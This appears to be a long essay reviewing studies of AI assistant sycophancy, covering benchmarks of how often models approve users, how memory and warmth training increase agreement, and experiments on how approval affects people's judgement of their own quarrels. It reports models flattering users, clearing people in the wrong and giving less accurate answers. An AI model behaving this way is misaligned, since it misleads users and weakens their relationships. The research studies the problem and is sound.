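| Chat with memory | The same verdict, with references to the first conversation | Neutral chat | Being remembered |
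| Flattering chat | A verdict that leans towards the user | Neutral chat | Flattery |

All participants have the first conversation, so the group with memory differs only in whether the assistant draws on it later. The assistant gives the same verdict with or without memory. Otherwise memory could make it more flattering, and researchers could not separate the effect of flattery from the effect of being remembered. Another group could receive flattery, a warm tone and memory together, in case the three have an effect only in combination.

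Someone who was in the right is not mistaken to grow more confident, so the researchers would also need the other party's account and a panel that read both sides without knowing which form of help anyone had received. They could check whether confidence rose among people the panel thought mistaken. To look for lost skill, they could ask participants to judge a new quarrel unaided. To look for a preference for the system over people, they could offer a choice between another session and a conversation with a trained adviser. One session would be too short for emotional dependence to develop.

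By the standard formula, a study needs about 390 people per group, or about 2,400 across all six groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups. Yazan and colleagues had far fewer participants than that, but Ibrahim and colleagues recruited more for their test of warning labels.

Melumad and Yun's experiments and the first one by Spatharioti and colleagues in effect compare the links with the plain page, though on factual topics. Yazan and colleagues compare neutral and warm chat. All of these studies can support the claim that assistants are not like search engines, but a difference between links and a finished page doesn't support the reason usually given for that claim. If that difference explained most of the gap between assistants and search engines, a developer could reduce the gap by showing people sources before a verdict, and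 even an assistant that never flattered would need that change. If the flattering chat had a different effect from the neutral one, showing sources first might do little, since the woman could read every page on the list and still remember only that the assistant had taken her side.

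## Tests of models: how much they flatter and what memory adds

AI flattery can harm people only if the assistants they use flatter them. Researchers can check this without recruiting anyone who needs advice, by sending the same prompts to many models and scoring the replies. They can also add a user's history before the prompt, or retrain a model to sound warmer, and see whether its judgments change. These tests measure what a model would tell the woman who missed the wedding, but not whether she would believe it.

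### How often models approve

In their first study, Cheng and colleagues gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models. Four were commercial models (GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash), and the other seven came from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen, which publish models for others to run. They ran the tests between March and August 2025, and newer models have since replaced all 11.

The first set of prompts contained 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered, mostly in popular Reddit comments and occasionally in advice columns. GPT-4o judged whether each human or model answer approved of what the user had done or planned to do. Among answers with a clear verdict, people approved in 39% of cases and the models in 77 to 94%.

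The paper describes this gap as models affirming users 48% more than humans do (49% in the abstract), but these figures are percentage points. The models' rates average about 87%, which is 48 points above the human rate of 39%. A rate 48% higher than 39% would be only 58%. The models affirmed users more than twice as often as people did.

Most answers gave no clear verdict, and the endorsement rate leaves them out. Cheng and colleagues published the underlying counts with an earlier version of the paper, and these make it possible to work out shares of all answers:

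| Who answered | Approved | Disapproved | No clear verdict | Endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 19% | 68% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 4% | 57% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 2% | 79% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18% | 5% | 77% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 11% | 3% | 86% | 77% |

Mistral-7B approved slightly less often than people, but its endorsement rate is almost twice theirs because it hardly ever disapproved. None of the 11 models disapproved in more than about 7% of its answers. The gap between models and people therefore comes from less criticism at least as much as from more praise, and for some models almost entirely from less criticism. Reddit voters may also favour blunt comments, which could explain part of the gap. The gap remained after counting implied approval, such as helping with a plan without commenting on it. However, the human annotators who checked GPT-4o's labels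 often disagreed about which answers implied approval and which were neutral.

The second set came from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum, where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers to judge it, much as the woman asks about her brother's wedding. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the top comment blamed the poster, and had the models give only a verdict. On average, the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases, and in 56% when they could answer freely.

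The human comparison figure is 0% only because the researchers selected posts whose writers the community had judged to be at fault. A coin toss would also clear about half of these posters. To tell flattery from poor judgement, we also need to know how often a model clears posters whom the community found blameless. Its approval still carries some information if it clears nearly all of them, but no information if it clears only half, in which case the problem is poor judgement rather than flattery.

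The third set consisted of 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, taken from another Reddit forum. In one, the writer considers pretending that late documents had been sent earlier and returned in the mail. On average, the models approved in 47% of their clear verdicts, from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek. GPT-5's rate was 57%, but it gave a clear verdict on only 8% of the statements, so it openly approved of about 4% of them. The models are built in broadly similar ways, so their approval rates would not vary this widely if the technology fixed the amount of flattery.

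### Adding two weeks of conversation

Cheng and colleagues' prompts came from strangers and included no conversation history. To find out what a history adds, Jain and colleagues had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks, for anything they would normally ask an assistant. The students made an average of 90 requests each, on topics including coursework, cooking, travel and stress.

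The researchers then took ten quarrels from the same Reddit forum, again with posters whom the community had blamed, and rewrote them so that any student might have asked about them. Each ended with a version of "Was I wrong?" They put these questions to five models, sometimes alone and sometimes after one of three kinds of added text:

- the student's own two weeks of conversation;
- a profile of the student that a model had extracted from that conversation, with an instruction to personalise the answer;
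- an unrelated conversation of the same length, assembled from exchanges that ChatGPT had generated about facts and writing tasks.

GPT-4o judged the replies, which were limited to 75 words. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong. On a sample of 300 replies, GPT-4o's judgement matched that of most human annotators about four times in five.

| Model | Found no fault, question alone | Change with own conversation | Change with profile |
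|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The paper prints these changes with percent signs, but they too are percentage points, because they estimate how much the chance of a reply finding no fault changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore found no fault with 30% of users who were in the wrong when it had no profile, and with roughly 75% when it had one.

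Suppose Gemini sides with 90% of users who are in the right, whether or not it has a profile of them (an invented figure, because the user was in the wrong in all ten quarrels). By Bayes' rule, a woman who is 60% sure she is right should then become about 82% sure if Gemini sides with her without a profile, but only about 64% sure if it has one. The reply may look just as thoughtful in both cases, and she cannot see that the second is weaker evidence.

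### Whether knowing the user makes a model agree

The obvious explanation is that a model flatters people more once it knows them. Several details of the experiment count against it.

Llama 4 Scout found no fault 15 percentage points more often after a conversation unrelated to the student. The increase was 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini. For Gemini and GPT, a long text of any kind had nearly the same effect as the student's own conversation. Llama's figures are the least reliable because it produced gibberish after 55% of the unrelated conversations and 38% of the real ones, and the researchers had to exclude those cases.

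The profile results are also hard to reconcile with this explanation. A profile summarises a conversation, so it cannot contain more about the student than the conversation does, yet for Claude Sonnet 4 the profile raised agreement by 33 points and the full conversation by 2. The profile was shorter and easier to use, but it also came with an instruction to personalise. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information the model is given.

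They also measured knowledge directly. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each wrote a description of the student's personality from the conversation, and the student rated how accurate it was. The researchers then fitted an equation of the form

$$y = \beta_1 \cdot \text{context} + \beta_2 \cdot (\text{context} \times \text{understanding}) + \dots,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the reply finds no fault and 0 otherwise, context is 1 if the model had the added text, and understanding runs from −2 for a very inaccurate description to +2 for a very accurate one. The remaining terms allow for the student's gender and politics and for differences between the quarrels. If models agreed with people because they knew them, $\beta_2$ should be positive. It did not differ significantly from zero. With only 38 students, though, the study could have missed a modest effect.

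Knowledge of the user did matter for perspective sycophancy, in which a model frames a subject through the user's own outlook. The same two models explained a possible government policy on each of ten political topics, with and without access to the student's conversation, and the student rated how closely each explanation matched their views on a four-point scale. Access to the conversation made no significant difference by itself. But when a model had guessed a student's politics very accurately, students rated its explanations about a quarter to half a point closer to their views than when it had made no guess. The students rated both the guesses and the explanations, so someone who liked a model's answers in general may have scored it higher on both.

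A model can thus learn a user's outlook and reflect it back to her, but the larger rise in approval seems to come from how a product presents stored information to the model. The researchers could test this by giving the model a stranger's profile with the same instruction to personalise. If approval rose just as much, knowledge of the user would not explain the rise, and a developer might prevent it by rewording the instruction.

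The experiment also leaves out the case that worries critics most, in which the profile already contains one side of the dispute. The quarrels had not happened to the students, so a profile could include that someone studied engineering and liked hiking, but nothing about the other person in the quarrel. If the woman has spent months complaining about her brother, her profile contains her side. Jain and colleagues also could not test the memory of commercial products, because developers do not give outside programs access to it.

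### When the stored facts bear on the question

A separate benchmark, *OP-Bench*, comes closer to that case. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) started from long-running conversations by 20 speakers and used a language model to write questions designed to make an assistant overuse what it had stored. Some questions had nothing to do with the user. For someone who often talked about cooking, one question asked about the difference between two web protocols, and an assistant lost marks if it brought up food. Others tested whether an assistant gave much the same answer to different questions. About a quarter of the 1,700 items tested sycophancy, using factual mistakes related to the user's profile, moral or social dilemmas that invited the assistant to take the user's side, and references to things the user had never told it.

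The researchers ran six models, each without memory and with four memory systems. Adding memory lowered the overall score by between 26% and 61%. That headline figure mostly concerns irrelevance and repetition, so the sycophancy scores are more useful here. They run from 0 for always giving in to 100 for never doing so:

| Model | Type of question | Without memory | With memory, across four systems |
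|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Factual mistakes | 81 | 38 to 44 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Dilemmas | 83 | 43 to 51 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Invented memories | 68 | 22 to 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Factual mistakes | 89 | 56 to 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Dilemmas | 88 | 56 to 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Invented memories | 26 | 14 to 17 |

The results for invented memories are odd, because a model with stored facts should be better at detecting that a claimed fact isn't among them. Some true memories of the user may instead make the model more likely to accept a plausible false one.

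The simplest of the four systems only looks up passages related to the question, while the others also build summaries or profiles. Looking up passages lowered the overall score the least, and usually the sycophancy scores too, though GPT-4o-mini's score on dilemmas was lowest with this system. Even so, it lowered the scores on factual mistakes and dilemmas by more than 20 points for both models in the table. A detailed description of the user may make the problem worse, but memory can apparently increase agreement without one.

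Hu and colleagues also found that the models' internal calculations gave stored memories more than twice as much weight per word as the user's question. The memory systems seldom left out stored facts, even when the question was about something else.

A language model wrote the questions to invite agreement, so the scores do not measure how often ordinary users would meet the problem. The researchers also did not test the models with a stranger's memories or unrelated text of the same length. Their results confirm that adding memory can make a model agree more, but they cannot separate the effect of knowing about the user from the effect of extra text. Jain and colleagues partly separated the two.

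### Training a model to sound warm

Persona may similarly influence advice by changing what the model says as well as how it sounds. Yazan and colleagues kept the facts the same in their warm and neutral chatbots, so their experiment could not test this. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested it in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations with assistants, rewrote each reply to be warmer while keeping its content, and retrained five models, from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o, on the result.

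They then asked the original and warm models questions with known answers about trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the model and the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The abstract of the later version in *Nature*, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, gives a rise of 10 to 30 points. That range presumably describes the worse cases, since the average rise in the first version was below 10 points on every type of question.

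When the user added a mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is London" to a question about the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The gap was already about 7 points when there was no belief to agree with, so the extra agreement accounts for roughly 4. When the user expressed sadness but no mistaken belief, the gap widened from about 7 points to 12. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. A warm model may therefore give less reliable answers to a user distressed about a family quarrel than to someone who asks the same thing calmly, though the tests used only factual questions and the results might differ for judgements about a quarrel.

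Any retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether something other than warmth had caused the errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which scored lower on one test. Their replies were shorter, but length explained little of the difference in errors. The researchers also retrained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were always lower than the warm models'. Warmth, rather than retraining in general, therefore seems to have caused the errors.

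Instructing two of the models to be warm, rather than training them to be, had a weaker and less consistent effect. This matters for products that let users choose a persona, because a friendly preset also works through an instruction. The team points out that people often soften hard truths or tell white lies to protect a relationship. A model that learned to write from human texts may have learned kindness and evasion together, which would explain why training it to be kinder also makes it more evasive.

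### Whether developers can train it out

A developer who wanted a kind assistant would have to accept a flattering one if warmth and flattery always came together. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) studied a related problem with warmth training, that it makes models easier to talk into producing harmful material. They asked whether the cause was empathy itself or the choice of training examples. In ordinary warm training conversations, the user is often pleasant and the assistant goes along with her. They rewrote the user's side to be disagreeable and paired it with replies that stayed warm while calming things down. In experiments on four models, this training made the models less vulnerable to such manipulation. The study was about safety, not flattery, but the idea would carry over. A developer could train on conversations in which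 a warm assistant kindly tells a user that she owes her brother an apology.

For one of their experiments with people, Cheng and colleagues made a chatbot that did not flatter simply by instructing GPT-4o to treat whatever the user had done as unjustified. A low endorsement rate on posts by people in the wrong therefore shows that a developer has fixed the problem only if the model still approves of people who were right.

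Fixes for memory have so far had drawbacks too. Hu and colleagues tried five methods that process stored facts after the system retrieves them, for example by condensing them or asking the model to consider whether each one is relevant. The methods that helped most raised the benchmark score by up to 20%, but some of them also made the assistant worse at recalling things it was supposed to know, by up to 8.5%. Gentler methods preserved recall but raised the score by less than 7%. With every method, the models still did much worse than they had without memory. All five methods leave the model itself unchanged, but a developer can also retrain it to give stored facts less weight.

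Newer models have not always flattered less, but there are signs that developers can do better. On requests for advice, GPT-5 had the same endorsement rate as GPT-4o, the model it replaced. GPT 5.1, which followed a few months later, showed no significant increase in agreement when Jain and colleagues gave it a profile, though it still found no fault in 41% of cases without one. The profile result shows that memory need not make a model more agreeable, but it does not show how OpenAI achieved this or whether the same would hold for ChatGPT's own memory.

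Botas and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 scored about zero for flattery when users discussed a factual claim, which is the best evidence that flattery about facts is correctable rather than inherent. But no model came close to that score when users set a task that took the claim for granted. A developer may have trained a model to hold its position when users openly disagree, but left it agreeable when the user's view is built into the request.

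These scores also come from questions of fact, where a developer can mark answers right or wrong and use those marks to train the model. Family quarrels have no agreed set of correct answers, so a developer could use the verdicts of many readers, such as those on Reddit, but this would train the model towards those readers' opinions. A comparable test for personal advice would also include indirect requests. The woman might never ask whether she was wrong, only for help with a message explaining to her brother why she had been right to stay away.

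## Experiments with a single conversation

In three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, Cheng and colleagues also tested whether a model's approval changes what people think or intend to do. Participants in two of the experiments read a reply to someone else's problem, and those in the third discussed a quarrel of their own.

For the reading experiments, Cheng and colleagues chose four posts from "Am I the Asshole" in which the top comment blamed the writer but GPT-4o did not. Each participant imagined having written one of the posts and read a reply that either approved of the writer's conduct or criticised it. GPT-4o wrote both kinds of reply, so they did not differ in whether a person or a machine had written them. Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the dilemma and rated how far they were in the right and how willing they would be to repair things,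 for example by apologising.

In the style experiment (study 2a, with 804 people), each kind of reply came in a warm, human-like version and a neutral, machine-like one. The source experiment (study 2b, with 801 people) used only the neutral versions. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had written every reply.

In the live chat (study 3), 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The approving chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial products did. In examples reproduced by the news site The Decoder, the approving chatbot supported a user's decision not to invite a sister, and the disapproving one said excluding a brother was unjustified.

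The paper reports the effects as percentages of the critical group's average rating, so a 62% rise does not mean that 62% more people felt they were right. The percentages and the differences in points together imply roughly these averages on the scale from 1 to 7:

| Experiment | In the right, after criticism | In the right, after approval | Change | Willing to repair, after criticism | Willing to repair, after approval | Change |
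|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 3.3 | 5.3 | +62% | 5.2 | 3.7 | −28% |
| Source | 3.6 | 5.1 | +43% | 4.9 | 3.9 | −21% |
| Live chat | 4.2 | 5.2 | +25% | 4.9 | 4.4 | −10% |

People who received approval felt about equally in the right in all three experiments. Those who received criticism felt more in the right when the quarrel was their own, perhaps because people defend their own conduct more strongly than a stranger's. In the live chat, which is the closest to real use, the effects were about 0.6 standard deviations for feeling in the right and about 0.25 for willingness to repair, judging by the paper's confidence intervals.

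Similarly, after criticism, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with 50% after approval. This may be partly because the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

Neither chatbot's verdict in the live chat depended on the merits of the case, so neither was evidence of who was right. Yet people's judgements differed by a full point depending on which chatbot they got. But nobody heard the other side of these quarrels, so some of the people who felt reassured may have deserved the reassurance.

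### A warm tone and a human author

In the style experiment, warmth had no detectable effect on either judgement or willingness to repair. It also did not make approval more influential, which it should have done if a friendly persona makes flattery more dangerous. The experiment could have missed a small effect, because its estimate for approval had a margin of about a third of a point either way and its estimate for style was probably about as precise. An effect that small would still be minor beside the two-point difference between approval and criticism.

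Style did affect trust in one respect. The adviser's approval raised people's belief in its integrity less when the reply was warm, perhaps because approval seems less sincere from a warm adviser.

Participants in this experiment read one reply to someone else's problem, so they could not grow attached to the adviser. The researchers also kept the verdict the same in both styles, whereas Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training a model to be warm can change what it says. The result is evidence against the idea that a friendly tone makes people accept flattery. A persona could still matter by making a model more approving, or by keeping people coming back for months.

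In the source experiment, people who thought a person had written the reply rated it more highly than people who thought an AI had. They also trusted the adviser's integrity more, by 1.09 points out of 7, and were more willing to return, by 0.67. But the approving reply affected both groups' judgement and willingness to repair about equally. As in the warning-label experiment, people trusted the AI less but did not discount its approval.

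These experiments support the worry about flattery, because the content of the reply changed what people concluded about their own conduct. They weaken the claims that persona causes this effect and that advice has a special power because it comes from an AI. The same words from a human stranger would apparently have worked as well. A friend might have had more influence because people trust her, or less because they know she always takes their side.

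The reading experiments also bear on search engines, though the paper does not discuss this. Participants read a fixed piece of text instead of holding a conversation, and some believed a stranger had written it, which is much like finding a sympathetic comment on a forum. If an approving comment has the same effect wherever people read it, the important difference between the tools is how likely each is to supply one. For these four posts, someone reading the forum would have seen a top comment that blamed the writer, while someone asking GPT-4o would have got approval.

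### How much flattery people would get anyway

Cheng and colleagues respond to the source result by arguing that, even if an approving reply from a model has no more effect than one from a person, a population that consults assistants will receive more approving replies. In their tests, models approved of users' conduct much more often than people did, and a model can give approval to anyone at any time.

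This difference in amount does not show that AI flattery differs in kind from human flattery, but it could still matter a great deal. A woman with one flattering friend and two blunt ones will hear some objections to her account of the wedding, but she may hear none if she stops asking the blunt ones.

The argument also depends on a fair estimate of how much people flatter each other. A commentary in the same issue of *Science*, *In defense of social friction* (2026), accepts that sycophantic AI distorts social judgement. But in July 2026 the journal published a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, which questioned the comparison with humans. According to the extracts in Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Meng objected that highly rated online comments may not represent ordinary social life, where people also flatter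 one another. Meng added that a less sycophantic assistant might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

In their published response, Cheng and colleagues said that the right comparison depends on the role people expect an assistant to play, and that users often expect several. They had compared the models with strangers who had no stake in the quarrel because many people see AI as a neutral outsider. Their results held when they used paid online workers instead of Reddit voters, but those workers were strangers too. They call it an open question whether friends and relatives would differ from the models more or less than strangers do. Until someone measures this, the supply argument shows that assistants approve more than strangers do, but not that they approve more than the people the woman would otherwise have asked.

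### Flattery that seems objective

In the source experiment, the researchers also asked participants how objective the adviser seemed. Approval had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. It made them more certain that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

This could be a reason to treat AI differently. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which people saw machines as more objective and authoritative than humans, and someone who thinks a verdict comes from a neutral machine might mistake flattery for an impartial judgment. If so, telling people that an AI had written the reply should have strengthened the effect, but it did not detectably do so. Perhaps the label did little to make the adviser seem objective, or people's greater trust in a human author offset its effect. Participants were also not randomly assigned to see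 the adviser as objective, so those whom the reply had already persuaded may have called it objective for that reason.

Participants rated approving and critical AI as equally objective, according to Stanford University (2026). The approving replies seldom told users outright that they were right. When a user asked about having misled a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, a model called the behaviour unconventional but attributed it to a sincere wish to understand the relationship. Such a reply lacks obvious signs of flattery, such as exclamation marks and compliments, so someone looking for them would not recognise it as flattery.

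People can recognise strong flattery when researchers ask about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones. The difference was 2.2 for ratings of uncritical agreement but about 0.5 for ratings of excitement. These results are compatible with Stanford's account, because a user may notice that an assistant agrees with everything she says and still think it fair if she believes she is right.

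### The missing neutral reply

Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, so their experiments cannot show how far either one moved people from where they would have been without advice. In the live chat, people rated themselves about 4.2 after criticism and 5.2 after approval. Criticism would account for the whole difference if people who got no advice would have rated themselves 5.2, and approval would if they would have rated themselves 4.2. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as implied approval. A group that described their conflicts but received no reply would have avoided that problem.

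Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. The neutral chatbot was not instructed to take a side, and a second step removed any validating language from its answers. Both chatbots had the same instructions about tone, so they differed mainly in how they responded to people's views.

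In one of their experiments, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of these chatbots. Those with the flattering one felt more recognised and valued (by 0.73 standard deviations) and more emotionally supported (0.54). They also got a greater sense of certainty from it (0.39), but there was no detectable difference in how much useful information they got. In another, 592 people talked to a chatbot and then thought about discussing the same situation with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had been flattered expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked it through enough (0.26). This is some evidence that flattery could lead people to prefer a chatbot to other people for advice, though each participant discussed only one problem on one day.

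Another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 1,099 people, is harder to fit with the *Science* results. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used the flattering chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who had used the neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. Criticism may therefore account for much of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found. But the studies measured different outcomes, and someone can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more. And if people hear neutral replies as approval, comparing flattery with neutrality will understate the effect of flattery.

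In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) criticise the *Science* experiments for lacking a comparison with no advice, and include one in their own. They gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as dividing three dollars with a stranger or investing money. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after a few minutes with an AI assistant. The assistant was either an ordinary one or one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

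The ordinary assistant was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's leaning, and it praised more than it criticised in every task. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. Of 249 researchers who made predictions beforehand, 82% expected it to push people's choices further apart. Flattery did weaken the effect. The more flattering assistant brought choices closer together by less, but it did not detectably push them further apart than deciding alone.

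Conlon and Schwardmann think that even the slanted replies contained facts and objections that people had overlooked. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary assistant improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Flattery may therefore make an assistant's advice worse, but still better than no advice.

It is unclear whether this would hold for a quarrel. Some of the tasks were moral, and the effect did not differ detectably between those and the rest. But none asked people to judge something they had already done to someone they knew, and a person dividing three dollars has little need to defend her character. The assistant also has the full rules of the task, whereas its only account of the wedding comes from the woman.

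### One-sided facts and praise

Flattery can change which considerations a reply includes and can also add praise. Steve Rathje and colleagues separated the two in three experiments on American politics with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments' designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*.

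In the first experiment, 1,083 people discussed gun control with GPT-4o. One version had no special instructions, another validated their views, and a third questioned them. A control group talked to the chatbot about owning cats and dogs. The second, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, added Claude and Gemini and compared chatbots that supplied facts with chatbots that only validated or disagreed.

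Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. People who talked to sycophantic chatbots also rated themselves further above average in traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the models without special instructions had no effect on attitudes, so the results show how flattery can affect people more than how products affected them at the time.

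The third experiment found that one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, while validation accounted for people's enjoyment. If this holds for personal advice, removing the compliments would make an assistant less enjoyable but no less misleading. Search engines have long supplied one-sided facts in response to slanted queries, so AI assistants would share with them the part of flattery that changes beliefs. Validation, which calculators and search engines mostly lack, would make people want to come back.

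*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), which has not been peer reviewed, gave people search answers for or against ranked-choice voting, an electoral system that many of them knew little about, in either a neutral or a flattering tone. The slant of the information strongly affected opinions, and the flattering tone had a smaller, separate effect. Tone may therefore have some effect on beliefs, despite the null result from the style experiment. That experiment varied warmth, though, which doesn't have to involve compliments.

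In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), Sun and Wang varied whether an assistant adapted its position on self-driving cars to match the user's and whether it complimented the user. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary, agreement without compliments increased trust, but people's attitudes towards the cars hardly changed.

### Intending to return

In the style experiment and the live chat, participants who received approval rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions about 13% higher than those who received criticism. Across the three experiments, they also rated the replies' quality about 9 to 15% higher. But nobody recorded whether participants actually went back or asked a friend less often. Preferring an approving adviser to a disapproving one is also quite ordinary, and would make sense even for someone who rarely asks for advice.

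Conlon and Schwardmann measured willingness to return by having participants choose a chatbot, with a small chance that the choice would decide which one they got later. People found the more flattering assistant less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and there was weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again. The ordinary assistant already flattered, so people may want approval only up to a point. If so, developers would have a reason to keep their products mildly flattering but not to keep increasing the flattery.

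People can also like an assistant less without using it less. Naveed and Fain found that participants rated the chatbot that put accuracy first an average of 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most flattering one. But they exchanged about as many messages with it, averaging 3.57 rounds per discussion compared with 3.28. However, these participants had agreed to hold the discussions, and outside an experiment they could have closed the window.

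All the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments lived in the United States and spoke fluent English, and their average age was 38. Countries differ in how readily people apologise to relatives and in how much they want an AI to seem human, so the size of the effect and the null result for warmth might both differ elsewhere. Even within the United States, a rating given minutes after one conversation cannot show whether a participant would take her next family quarrel to the assistant or to her sister.

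## Trials lasting several weeks

Some kinds of dependence develop too slowly to show up in a single session, so researchers have to randomly assign people to different versions of an assistant and bring them back to it for days or weeks. Hannah Rose Kirk, who led the paper on socioaffective alignment, later ran the largest trial of this kind with colleagues at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The trial tested the paper's argument that persona and memory can turn use into a relationship.

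For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited a sample of 2,028 British adults that matched the census in age, gender and race. Participants talked to an AI assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly varied how relationship-seeking the assistant was, whether it remembered earlier conversations, and whether participants discussed personal matters, such as health and relationships, or debated government policy. In a companion trial, 1,506 other people had one session and answered more questions about a month later.

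### A persona set by a number

The assistant was Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Like other language models, it passes text through a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers made another list of the same length, a steering vector, and added a multiple of it to the activations at one layer:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

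Here $h$ is the model's own activations, $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ is the dose. The researchers found $v$ using about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They adjusted $v$ until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more probable and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding ones more probable. They left the rest of the model unchanged.

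The trial used five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At +1 the model joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and told users about itself. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it was ordinary Llama. In a preliminary study, 297 people judged the model steadily more sociable and human-like as the dose rose, with little loss of coherence.

Instructing a model to be warm or cold would have been simpler than steering it, but a participant can undo an instruction by asking the model to "act more like a tool". When the researchers simulated such requests, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. However, this test used stronger steering than the trial did.

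The steering vector that changed the model's persona also made it more sycophantic. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. The trial used smaller doses, so the gap between its warmest and coldest versions was probably smaller, but the warmer versions were still more sycophantic. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found the same side effect when they trained models to be warm. Any effect of persona in this trial may therefore come partly from flattery.

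### Less liking and more attachment

Most of the results compare people who used either of the two relationship-seeking versions with people who used either of the two relationship-avoiding ones. The differences below, on scales from 0 to 100, are therefore between a warm assistant and a deliberately cold one. They would probably be smaller between a warm assistant and an ordinary one.

| What participants rated | Warm minus cold, in points |
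|---|---|
| How engaging the assistant was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | No detectable difference |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

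Kirk and colleagues call the sadness separation distress. Their measure of reliance combined wishing to talk to the assistant about problems between sessions with having used its information or advice that week. The friend rating changed most, though people on average still saw the assistant more as a tool than a friend.

The appeal of the warm versions faded. In the first session people found them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points, partly because people had come to find the cold versions more engaging than they had at first. Sadness at the end of the week increased in every group, slightly faster with the warm versions. People also felt less and less understood.

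Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting it, because a gambler can crave another game while enjoying the games less. Kirk and colleagues see an early sign of this split in their results. But most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the assistant. People may feel some regret when any daily routine ends, even a paid study. That could explain why sadness rose in every group, but not why people with warm assistants were sadder than people with cold ones.

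To see whether people would act on their attachment, the researchers told them at the end that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the assistant or leave at once. Saying goodbye took unpaid time, yet 44% did so. The rate was highest with the moderately warm version (+0.5) but also high at the coldest setting, so warm and cold versions did not differ overall. At the coldest setting, 16% of those who said goodbye felt worse about the assistant afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% at the other settings.

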